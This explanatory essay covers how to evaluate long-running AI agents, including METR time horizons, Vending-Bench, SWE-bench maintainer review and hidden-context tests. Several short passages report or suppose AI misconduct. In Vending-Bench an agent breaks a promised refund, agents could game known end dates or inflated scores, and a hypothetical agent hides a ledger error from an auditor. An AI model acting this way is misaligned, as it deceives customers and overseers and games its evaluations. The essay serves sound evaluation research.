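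The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the fractions of runs that got past each failure date, counting only runs still under observation at the time. Nine of ten runs got past day 4, six of seven got past day 8, and five of six got past day 9. The estimated chance of getting through ten days is therefore 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6, or about 64%. Counting the crashed runs as successes would have given 70%. Averaging the three failure dates would have given a typical lifetime of seven days, although half the runs lasted beyond day 9.

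The estimate assumes that the crash was unrelated to how close a run was to failing. This is reasonable if a power cut stopped the run, but not if the agent used up its budget repeating the same steps.

If the risk of failure is the same every day, an evaluator who sees no failures in N days can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 3/N times a day. Showing this way that it makes less than one serious error a year takes about three years of error-free running. Those years can be split across many short runs, but only if the risk stays constant as a run gets longer. If small mistakes in the ledger pile up, 156 separate one-week runs don't show how likely the agent is to fail in its thirtieth week.

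### METR's time horizon measures difficulty

The task-completion time horizon, the best-known "horizon" in AI evaluation, is a measure of an agent's ability, not a run horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed it to express that ability in human terms. It is how long humans take to complete tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

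To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human time. Then an agent attempts each task several times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

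Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. In the notation of a METR post on the model's assumptions, h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula there can be rearranged as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h, the chance of success is one half. For an agent with h = 8 hours and β = 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The same agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

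An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's chance of success also varies from one 8-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

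Repeating a short task does not make it a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying forty unrelated invoices would be forty small tasks. They would become one longer task if there were only enough cash to pay thirty, because each payment would then limit the later ones.

The human times also come from people new to the work, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. METR has found that insiders can be much faster on work they know. The horizon also depends heavily on the field. In a METR note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The software figure is therefore a poor guide for a company whose agent has to click through an old accounting program.

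### Where the long end became unreliable

By January 2026 the measure needed more long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and had estimated how long the others would take. No task was longer than 30 hours.

In May, METR warned when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Locating the curve's 50% point requires tasks the agent often fails as well as tasks it often passes, and the newest models were passing most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

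So small choices change the result a lot near the edge of the suite. METR's post on its modelling assumptions reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. When the analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 had done very well.

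The human times are uncertain too. The same analysis put 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four of the true length. People also sometimes give up, and METR leaves those attempts out of the average. Survival analysis would treat a failed six-hour attempt as censored, meaning that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

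Even when human time is measured perfectly, the same increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for an AI. In the new fit, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

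Kwa thinks that a horizon of months has no single meaning. Every task in the suite is self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the person's whole job alone. Kwa sees no right answer, and extrapolating the trend line to three years would not provide one, because the suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

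High reliability raises a different problem, which is that measuring it takes many tasks with very few errors. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths. The discounting example shows why a number of that size is plausible, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. An evaluator who wants to show that the invoice agent gets 98 of 100 invoices right needs an answer key that is wrong on far fewer than 2 in 100.

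### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, replaced the saturated measurements. It covers public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended.

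Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months, and the 1.1 suite gave 131 days for the period since 2023.

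Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates. If they are as rough as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 or 160. The errors largely cancel out over many tasks unless METR's staff consistently overestimate or underestimate long projects, which is hard to check because each check takes someone a week or more.

The open-ended tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed a new AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below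 the bar" for models a year earlier. Since the staff still found none of the designs useful, the bar is apparently somewhat below what METR would use.

This is quick progress on a handful of tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish. Part of the reason is the run horizon. A program can be tested the same afternoon, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good, so a person who scores it today is forecasting that result.

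In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work assigned by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) tried to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. According to Faisal, Naam's time horizons for real work at an 80% success rate are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of model capability rather than measuring them, and some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. But even a much smaller gap would be reason enough for the invoice company to run its own tests.

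### Watching an agent for twelve hours or a year

Other evaluators have lengthened the run itself. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The tasks range from engineering to legal work and take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent can test its work locally, submit it to a separate judge, and use the judge's feedback to improve it. The researchers ran five models three times on every task and recorded the best score so far at each point. They extended 80 tasks to 28 hours and 18 tasks to 72 hours.

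In the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 rose from 36.8 at two hours to 48.4 at twelve. All five models finished in the same order they held at two hours, so a two-hour run would have been enough to rank them. But stopping then would have missed about a quarter of the best agent's final score.

The average score follows a curve of the form

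S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling and t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it. It is nearly METR's curve in reverse, but with a different clock: t is now the time the agent has been running, not the time a person would need. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the twelve-hour average to within about one point. An evaluator can use such a fit to decide when further running is no longer worth the money.

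It works only for averages over many tasks, because scores in single runs rise in jumps. In one run, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions, of which 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. A long run can also achieve more than repeated short ones, because the agent learns along the way. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous twelve-hour run, but 36.1 as the best of six fresh two-hour attempts.

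A best-so-far score can never fall, however. This suits a search for a faster algorithm, where the agent can keep its best version and discard the rest. The invoice agent can't return to the time before it paid the fraudster, so its evaluator has to score the state in which it leaves the company, including any damage it did after its score peaked.

Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, comes closer to that. An agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But its worst run ended below the initial $500. Some agents misread a delivery date,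 concluded that the business was collapsing and never recovered. A shorter test, or reporting only the average, would have made these agents look safer than they were.

The second version lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 on it in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs has also let agents run real shops, beginning with Anthropic's Project Vend.

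### When the agent knows the end date

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the agent to maximise its bank balance after one year. A sensible agent would therefore stop buying stock in the last weeks and sell what is left, which would make little sense for a business that continues after the year ends. The original Vending-Bench gave the agent less reason to do this because it counted unsold stock towards the agent's worth.

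An agent that knows when a run will end also has less reason to keep its promises. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 told a customer it would refund a purchase, then decided not to on the grounds that every dollar counted. The scoring gave it no reason to pay the refund, since losing the customer's trust would not affect its balance. It is hard to tell from one case how much the end date contributed, because the agent might have kept the money anyway.

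The same thing can happen with more routine work. Suppose the invoice agent could spend two hours writing notes on the pump dispute for whoever handles the next bill, and the notes would save ten minutes a week. It would take twelve weeks to save the time spent writing them. If the run ends on Friday, they are a waste of time. If the run has a 2% chance of ending each week, it will last another 50 weeks on average, and the agent should write them. An evaluator who marks the agent down for leaving no notes in a one-week test may be penalising it for correctly calculating that they would take longer to write than they would save.

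Hiding the end date helps, and stopping at random helps more, because an agent that faces the same chance of stopping at every step can't plan around a known final week. It may still guess that a test will be short. Evaluators can also assign a value to what the agent leaves behind, such as unsold stock, open disputes or a supplier's goodwill. This removes much of the incentive to run down the business, but evaluators have to choose the values, and an agent may learn to produce whatever they have overvalued.

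For most suites, it makes sense to give the agent the deadline it would have in use. The finance manager's "by Friday" belongs in the test because it is part of the job, unlike the date when the evaluator's budget runs out.

### An error that surfaces at the audit

Suppose the invoice agent pays the disputed pump bill in June. The €8,000 bill is below the limit for a second approval, and the supplier has sent it under a new number, so no simple duplicate check catches it. A purchase order exists, and the warehouse recorded a delivery. Nobody complains, because the only outsider who knows about the payment is the supplier who received it. In January, about 150 working days later, the auditor compares payments with the file of open disputes and finds the mistake.

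The agent gets full marks if the test ends on Friday. Discounting is only slightly better. With g = 0.99 per working day, the loss counts for 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of its size, or about €1,770. With g = 0.99 per action and 60 actions a day, it counts for almost nothing.

Both figures are wrong because they treat the end of the agent's work as the end of its effects. The factor of 0.99 accounts for the chance that the run will stop. If the company replaces the agent in September, the €8,000 will still be missing in January. The only good reason to discount the loss is the cost of waiting for money, which at 5% a year is about €230. The evaluator should therefore use the chance of stopping to limit how long the agent acts, and count losses at full value whenever they surface.

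This doesn't require seven months of simulation. An evaluator who planted the disputed bill knows on Friday that the payment was wrong and can mark it at once. For mistakes that nobody planted, an accountant can audit the books at the end of the week as if it were January. The evaluator can also stop the agent, run a script that moves the simulated company forward to January, and see what the error led to. But a script leaves out the agent's chances to correct the error. In July, for example, the supplier might send a statement of account that doesn't match the ledger, and a good agent would notice and ask for the money back.

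To test that, the evaluator can start a run in December, with the June mistake already in the books. The agent might find and report the mistake, overlook it, or edit the ledger to hide it from the auditor. The agent would never face this choice in a suite of one-week runs that all start with clean books.

Late discovery also makes the company's own records undercount recent errors, because recent payments are censored. A November payment that nobody has questioned by December may still turn out to be wrong. Suppose that 6 of 3,000 recent payments were found to be wrong within a month, and that past audits show only 30% of errors are found that fast. The best estimate of the total is then 20 errors. If a dashboard shows fewer errors for last month than for last spring, the reason may only be that last month's payments haven't been audited yet.

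The evaluator still has to decide which later events to attribute to the agent. If the small workshop closes in spring, the agent's late payment may have contributed, but so may three other customers and a rent increase. In a simulated world, the evaluator can run the same months twice, once with the payment on time and once without, and attribute any difference in outcomes to the delay. This is impossible outside a simulation, so it is better to agree on a rule beforehand. For the invoice agent, the claim could specify that the agent works for one week and that an error counts in full if it is discovered before the next annual audit closes. The claim would then not cover an error that a tax inspector first finds five years later.

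## Deciding how much context to give the agent and the graders

After settling the claim and the run horizon, an evaluator still has to decide what to tell the agent. In the invented company, a careful evaluator might rewrite the finance manager's message to say, "Pay every invoice in the folder that falls due on or before Friday. Skip copies, and skip the pump bill, which we are disputing." Only one set of payments satisfies this instruction, so a script can mark the result, and paying the pump bill is clearly the agent's error.

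The finance manager would never write it, though, because working out which invoices need a warning is most of the agent's job. His own version, "pay what is due by Friday", makes a more realistic test, but a failure is harder to interpret. If the agent pays the pump bill, it may have been careless, or it may have had no access to anything that mentioned the dispute. Some cases also have no single right answer. For example, two sensible managers could disagree about whether to pay the workshop early.

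METR keeps the tasks in its time-horizon suite self-contained so that they are fair to both the agents and the people it times. It acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code.

### Training to the test

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to optimise for, which is another reason to distrust self-contained tasks. Reinforcement learning, like a benchmark, needs many tasks with automatic scores, and some evaluation platforms are also used as training platforms. A model can then learn to score well without gaining the ability the score is meant to measure. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits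 when it doesn't know, but it would be worse in a clinic.

Optimising for a task is harmless in itself. A bookkeeper who practises on ten thousand clear-cut invoices gets good at invoices. It does harm when the score omits something the company cares about, or when the model has already seen the test cases. A vague instruction prevents neither problem. If the evaluator sent the agent the finance manager's one-line request and had a script check which payments left the account, a developer could train on that test just as easily as on one with detailed instructions. Keeping the test cases private would help more than making the instruction vague.

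One can test this argument by comparing automatic scores with a knowledgeable person's ratings of the same work. If the argument is right, the automatic scores should be higher, and the gap should grow as developers train harder.

### What insiders know

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses "context" more narrowly, to mean information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, the maintainer of a software package remembers its past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and can tell whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

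A skilled newcomer can do a low-context task about as well as an insider, but is at a large disadvantage on a high-context task, where it helps to know the organisation, project or people. Samuel Albanie, in a comment on METR's paper, distinguishes the two by how much a person gains from onboarding, and notes that tasks lie on a spectrum.

To see how large the advantage can be, METR took five real issues from one of its own code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it. They then compared the repository's maintainers with outside contractors on four pieces of work:

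| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On issue 8, the real gap was wider than the difference in times, because a score of 0.25 means the work still needed changes before METR could use it. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors' times generally predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not.

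But the contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and had to look up what a program was for. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

Four comparisons can't establish a typical ratio, and some of the gap may reflect skill, since METR presumably hires people who are good at this kind of work. Still, Witkin and Albanie draw different conclusions from the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times are inflated. If a task takes a contractor five hours and an expert insider one, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how well an agent could replace the insider. Albanie expects agents to catch up. They read far faster than people, but developers seldom give them the emails, chat threads and plans that a new employee absorbs. He predicts that agents given this material will gain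 at least most of what people gain from onboarding.

Both could be right, because Witkin describes an agent without onboarding and Albanie describes one with it. Time horizons have since grown faster than the 2025 trend, as Albanie predicted, but METR measured them mostly on self-contained tasks, so this is weak evidence for his explanation. The weaker results that OpenAI reported on its own employees' work suggest that a gap remains. An evaluator should give the invoice agent whatever onboarding material the company will give it when deployed.

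### What messiness predicted

Missing context is only one way real work differs from tests. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors and scored each of their longer tasks by how many were present. A few factors concern context, such as whether the agent must seek out information or whether the instructions leave part of the scoring unexplained. Others concern limited resources, irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, or opponents who exploit errors.

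The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The invoice job would score about 9 because it comes from real life, cash is limited, a payment is hard to undo, an early mistake can do permanent damage, and new bills arrive while the agent works. Fraudsters also exploit weaknesses, the agent has to look for information, nobody has fully explained what counts as success, and there is no ready way to check an answer.

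Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8% compared with what a task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. But models improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

Witkin thinks the success rate matters more than its trend, and points out that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That half also contains more of the long tasks, so messiness isn't the only reason for the low success rates. The researchers chose the messiness factors partly because they expected them to make tasks hard for models, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. Results on METR's open-ended tasks of November 2026 are broadly similar, with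 models improving from a low starting point.

Removing context doesn't always make a task harder for an agent. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a collection of files, and the prompt told it to look in "the AR report". METR made a messier version with meaningless file names and no mention of the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The report was actually called the "ARA report", so in the original version o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. It searched more widely when the prompt didn't mention the report.

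### Shortening the prompts in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, includes a more direct experiment. Its prompts normally contain the full context of each task. Experts judge whether a model's work or a professional's is better, without being told which is which.

For the experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing directions to data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the task, and detailed formatting requirements. GPT-5 did worse, and the researchers observed that it struggled to work out the missing context.

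Some of these omissions are fairer than others. A good agent should find a missing figure by opening the files, but it can only guess that a client likes landscape pages if no file mentions it, so the test mostly measures luck on that point. An evaluator who shortens a prompt should therefore note where the agent could still find each removed fact. The experiment covers only GPT-5, on an early version of the task set. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may lose less performance when prompts are shortened.

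### Telling the graders what the agent was not told

Graders need context too. A person who asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" may have high blood pressure, and a grader who doesn't know this can hardly say which of two answers is better. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tried supplying the missing facts:

1. They sampled 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to test language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some overlap.
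2. Three language models picked out 1,881 questions that all of them thought needed more context. For each one, the models wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?"
3. The three models voted on the follow-up questions, and the researchers kept those that all three considered important, about nine per original question. When people checked a sample, they judged 76% of the follow-up questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.
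4. GPT-4o chose one answer to each follow-up question, so that together they described a consistent user.
5. Judges compared answers from two models under three conditions: nobody saw the context, only the judges saw it, or both the judges and the models saw it.

Three people judged each comparison, on 100 questions per pair of models in each condition. Five language models also judged every comparison. Agreement among people, measured as the share of judgements that matched the majority, was 66–71% without context, 71–75% when only the judges had context, and 74–76% when the models being compared had it too. Among the language model judges, the corresponding figures were 64–73%, 75–81% and 75–76%.

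Even random choices produce high scores on this measure. Three people who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would score 75% on average, or 63% if they chose at random among the two answers and a tie. Without context, the human judges agreed about as much as they might have by guessing. Adding context increased agreement, although only one of the improvements among the human judges was statistically significant.

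The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, in the order of their names. The rest were ties.

| Models | Judges | No context | Judges only | Judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| | Automatic | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 68, 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| | Automatic | 47, 47 | 45, 55 | 75, 24 |
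| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |
| | Automatic | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 64, 36 |

Giving context only to the judges changed the automatic judges' favourite in all three pairs, though Claude and Llama had been almost level before. It didn't change the human judges' favourite in any pair. Context made the automatic judges more consistent, but it brought them into agreement with people only on Gemma versus Jamba, and into disagreement on the other two pairs. The researchers suggest that automatic judges may explicitly check whether an answer meets each stated condition, which would magnify small differences.

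When the models also had the context, people and automatic judges preferred the same model in every pair. But the models wrote new answers for this condition, so the results also reflect how well each model used the context. All the models date from 2024, so the current rankings will be different, but evaluations still need to separate these conditions.

For the invoice agent, a follow-up question might be "Does the company need this cash for Monday's wages?" The evaluator could run the week once with "yes" and once with "no", give the answer to both the agent and the grader, and see whether the payments change. If only the grader has the answer, the evaluator learns which assumption the agent makes by default. Marking the agent down for that assumption would be unfair unless it could have looked up the answer or asked.

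An insider may not need such a list. When Kwa and colleagues had people score the work on METR's internal issues, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, while different contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. The maintainers were also faster, taking three and a half minutes per submission compared with the contractors' eight.

### Patches that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source software project and runs automated tests on its patch, or proposed code change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code.

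Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. If patches that failed the tests are counted as rejected, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

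Some patches that passed the tests were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere. Some didn't properly fix the issue, which the tests should have caught. The tests rarely failed a patch that maintainers would have accepted. A small check of failed patches found this for only 1 of 27 issues.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for a patch to pass. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

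The automatic scores were higher than expert judgement, as one would expect from Kapoor and colleagues' argument. It is much less certain that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. And most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure directly.

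Missing context could also explain part of the gap. In the smaller study in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the 15 patches they reviewed ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR suggested that training on automatic scores might contribute to such results, but also that project-specific instructions might help. An evaluator could test this by adding the project's standards to the prompt. If most of the gap disappears, the agent could meet the standards but hadn't known, or hadn't checked, what they were.

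Graders should not be told who did the work. METR didn't tell its maintainers whether a patch came from a person or an AI. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even after the changes had passed automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. Hiding this information takes some care. GDPval's researchers removed model names from the files, but Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

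### A check with two bookkeepers

An evaluator can estimate how much context a task is missing by giving the task to a skilled outsider and an insider. Suppose the invented company's bookkeeper and one from another firm each process the same forty invoices. The outsider gets exactly the instruction, files and tools that the agent will get. The finance manager, who knows all the facts, then decides the right action for each invoice.

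The insider takes 120 minutes and gets 39 invoices right. The outsider takes 400 minutes and gets 32 right. The evaluator goes through the outsider's eight mistakes with her and asks which fact would have changed her decision:

- Three depended on old emails in the mailbox, including those about the pump. The agent can read them too, so the evaluator leaves these cases alone.
- Two depended on the staff handbook, which she couldn't open. If the agent will have the handbook at work, it should have it in the test.
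- Two depended on the finance manager's plans for Monday's wages, which he had told only his own bookkeeper. The evaluator can add them to the instruction, or let the agent ask him and count that as correct.
- In one case she misread a date, which has nothing to do with context.

Missing context therefore affected seven of the forty decisions, and four of those need a change to the test. The evaluator should check the changes with a new outsider, because the first one now knows about the pump. Using several people in each role would be better, since a difference of one or two invoices could be due to chance.

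The times are harder to interpret because the insider may simply work faster. To separate speed from context, the two bookkeepers can also process the other firm's invoices. Say that the outsider, now on home ground, takes 4 minutes per invoice and the company's bookkeeper takes 9. At the invented company, the times were 10 minutes for the outsider and 3 for the insider. If unfamiliarity multiplies anyone's time by the same factor c, then

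c² = (10 × 9) / (3 × 4) = 7.5,

so c is about 2.7. Each person and each firm appears once above the line and once below it, so differences in personal speed and in the difficulty of the two firms' invoices cancel out. The original ratio of 400 to 120, or 3.3, had overstated the effect of context.

A ratio near 1, with equally good decisions, would suggest a low-context task that the evaluator can score from the instruction alone. A task with a large gap can still be a good one, but the evaluator should know where the missing facts are before blaming the agent for not using them.

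The check can miss context the agent needs, because the agent may lack knowledge that both bookkeepers share. An agent may know every accounting program and still miss something that any bookkeeper would take for granted. The check also can't reveal facts that neither bookkeeper has. If nobody at the company has heard that a court froze a supplier's account, both bookkeepers will pay the bill, and the finance manager will mark both of them correct.

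## Testing whether an agent finds what it was not told

An evaluator who knows where each fact is can deliberately leave one out of the instruction and watch what the agent does. A fact is hidden context if the instruction omits it but the agent can discover it or ask about it. In the invented company, the evaluator puts the resent pump bill in the mailbox, leaves the emails about the dispute where they are, and sends the usual instruction, "pay what is due by Friday". The agent may find the emails and hold the payment, ask the finance manager about the bill, or pay €8,000 that the company disputes.

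If the agent pays the bill, it may never have looked for a dispute, or it may have read the emails and paid anyway. A second version of the test, in which the instruction mentions the dispute, can distinguish these cases. An agent that withholds payment only in this version can act on the dispute when told about it but fails to find it alone. Because an agent's behavior varies, each version needs several runs.

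### Requirements that users leave unstated

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 phone tasks of this type at the data company Labelbox. Each starts with an ordinary request and has a catch that the agent can discover by checking the phone. There are four kinds of catch:

- Implicit reasoning (70 tasks). The situation changes what the request means. Someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
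- Catastrophic risk (56 tasks). "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't extend to files that have no backup.
- Privacy and security (46 tasks). Before forwarding a project's emails to a new vendor, the agent should take out the internal comments on pricing.
- Accessibility (33 tasks). A user with poor sight who wants to video-call her grandmother also needs larger type and higher contrast.

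One readable text file describes the whole world of a task. In the paper's main example, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides the request and a label, the file has four parts:

- The context gives the date, the time and the phone model.
- The entities are the Bluetooth manager, the podcast app and two groups of sound settings. Each has a current state and a few actions. Mono audio is off, so each earbud would play only one stereo channel, and the balance is far to the right, at 0.85.
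- The execution rules say how the world reacts, and the agent cannot see them. Under one rule, changing the mono setting pauses the podcast.
- The rubric lists what must be true at the end: the colleague's AirPods are connected, mono audio is on, the balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the podcast is playing through the AirPods.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone without seeing the rubric. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose it because it gave the most consistent results when they repeated the same actions. The agent picks one action at a time, and Opus checks whether the rules allow it, updates the state and returns a result. After at most 50 steps, GPT-5.2 compares the outcome with the rubric. GPT-5 passed the AirPods task in eight actions. It checked the audio settings without being told to, corrected both, and restarted the podcast.

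A wrong action usually triggers no warning, because the researchers wanted the agent to reach the end of the task before it failed. This is realistic for payments, since a transfer to a fraudster goes through like any other.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models, meeting every condition in 48.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 managed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.1, 27.3%. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.1 scored only 20.5%. The agents usually did part of the job. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the conditions in an average task. In 156 partly successful runs, agents repeatedly acted without looking around first, switched on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

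These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the tasks were selected to be difficult. A language model drafted each task and kept making it harder until another model failed it. Human experts then checked that the catch was fair, and the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one got full marks. The newest models in the study also date from late 2025. The descriptions of how agents fail are therefore more useful than the scores.

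Even a concrete rubric contains judgements about what people want. The phone's owner may have set the balance to 0.85 because of weak hearing in one ear. The rubric requires the agent to centre the balance, but not to mention the change or restore the original setting later. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their tasks reflect their own view of what users expect, which may differ across cultures and age groups. Their agents also had no way to ask users what they wanted.

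### Adjusting the number of gaps and decoys

In *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent fills in the hidden slots of a 35-slot timetable. The evaluator sets the length of the task by choosing how many slots to hide, and its difficulty by choosing how many decoys to include. A decoy fits its slot but breaks a limit on the timetable as a whole.

In one example, a timetable slot needs a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. Of 25 candidates, 17 break a condition on the slot. Another 7 meet those conditions but push the timetable past an overall limit, such as its total price, so only one course is correct. The agent can filter courses by attribute and use two tools to check whether its choices are valid, but the tools don't show what is wrong with an invalid choice.

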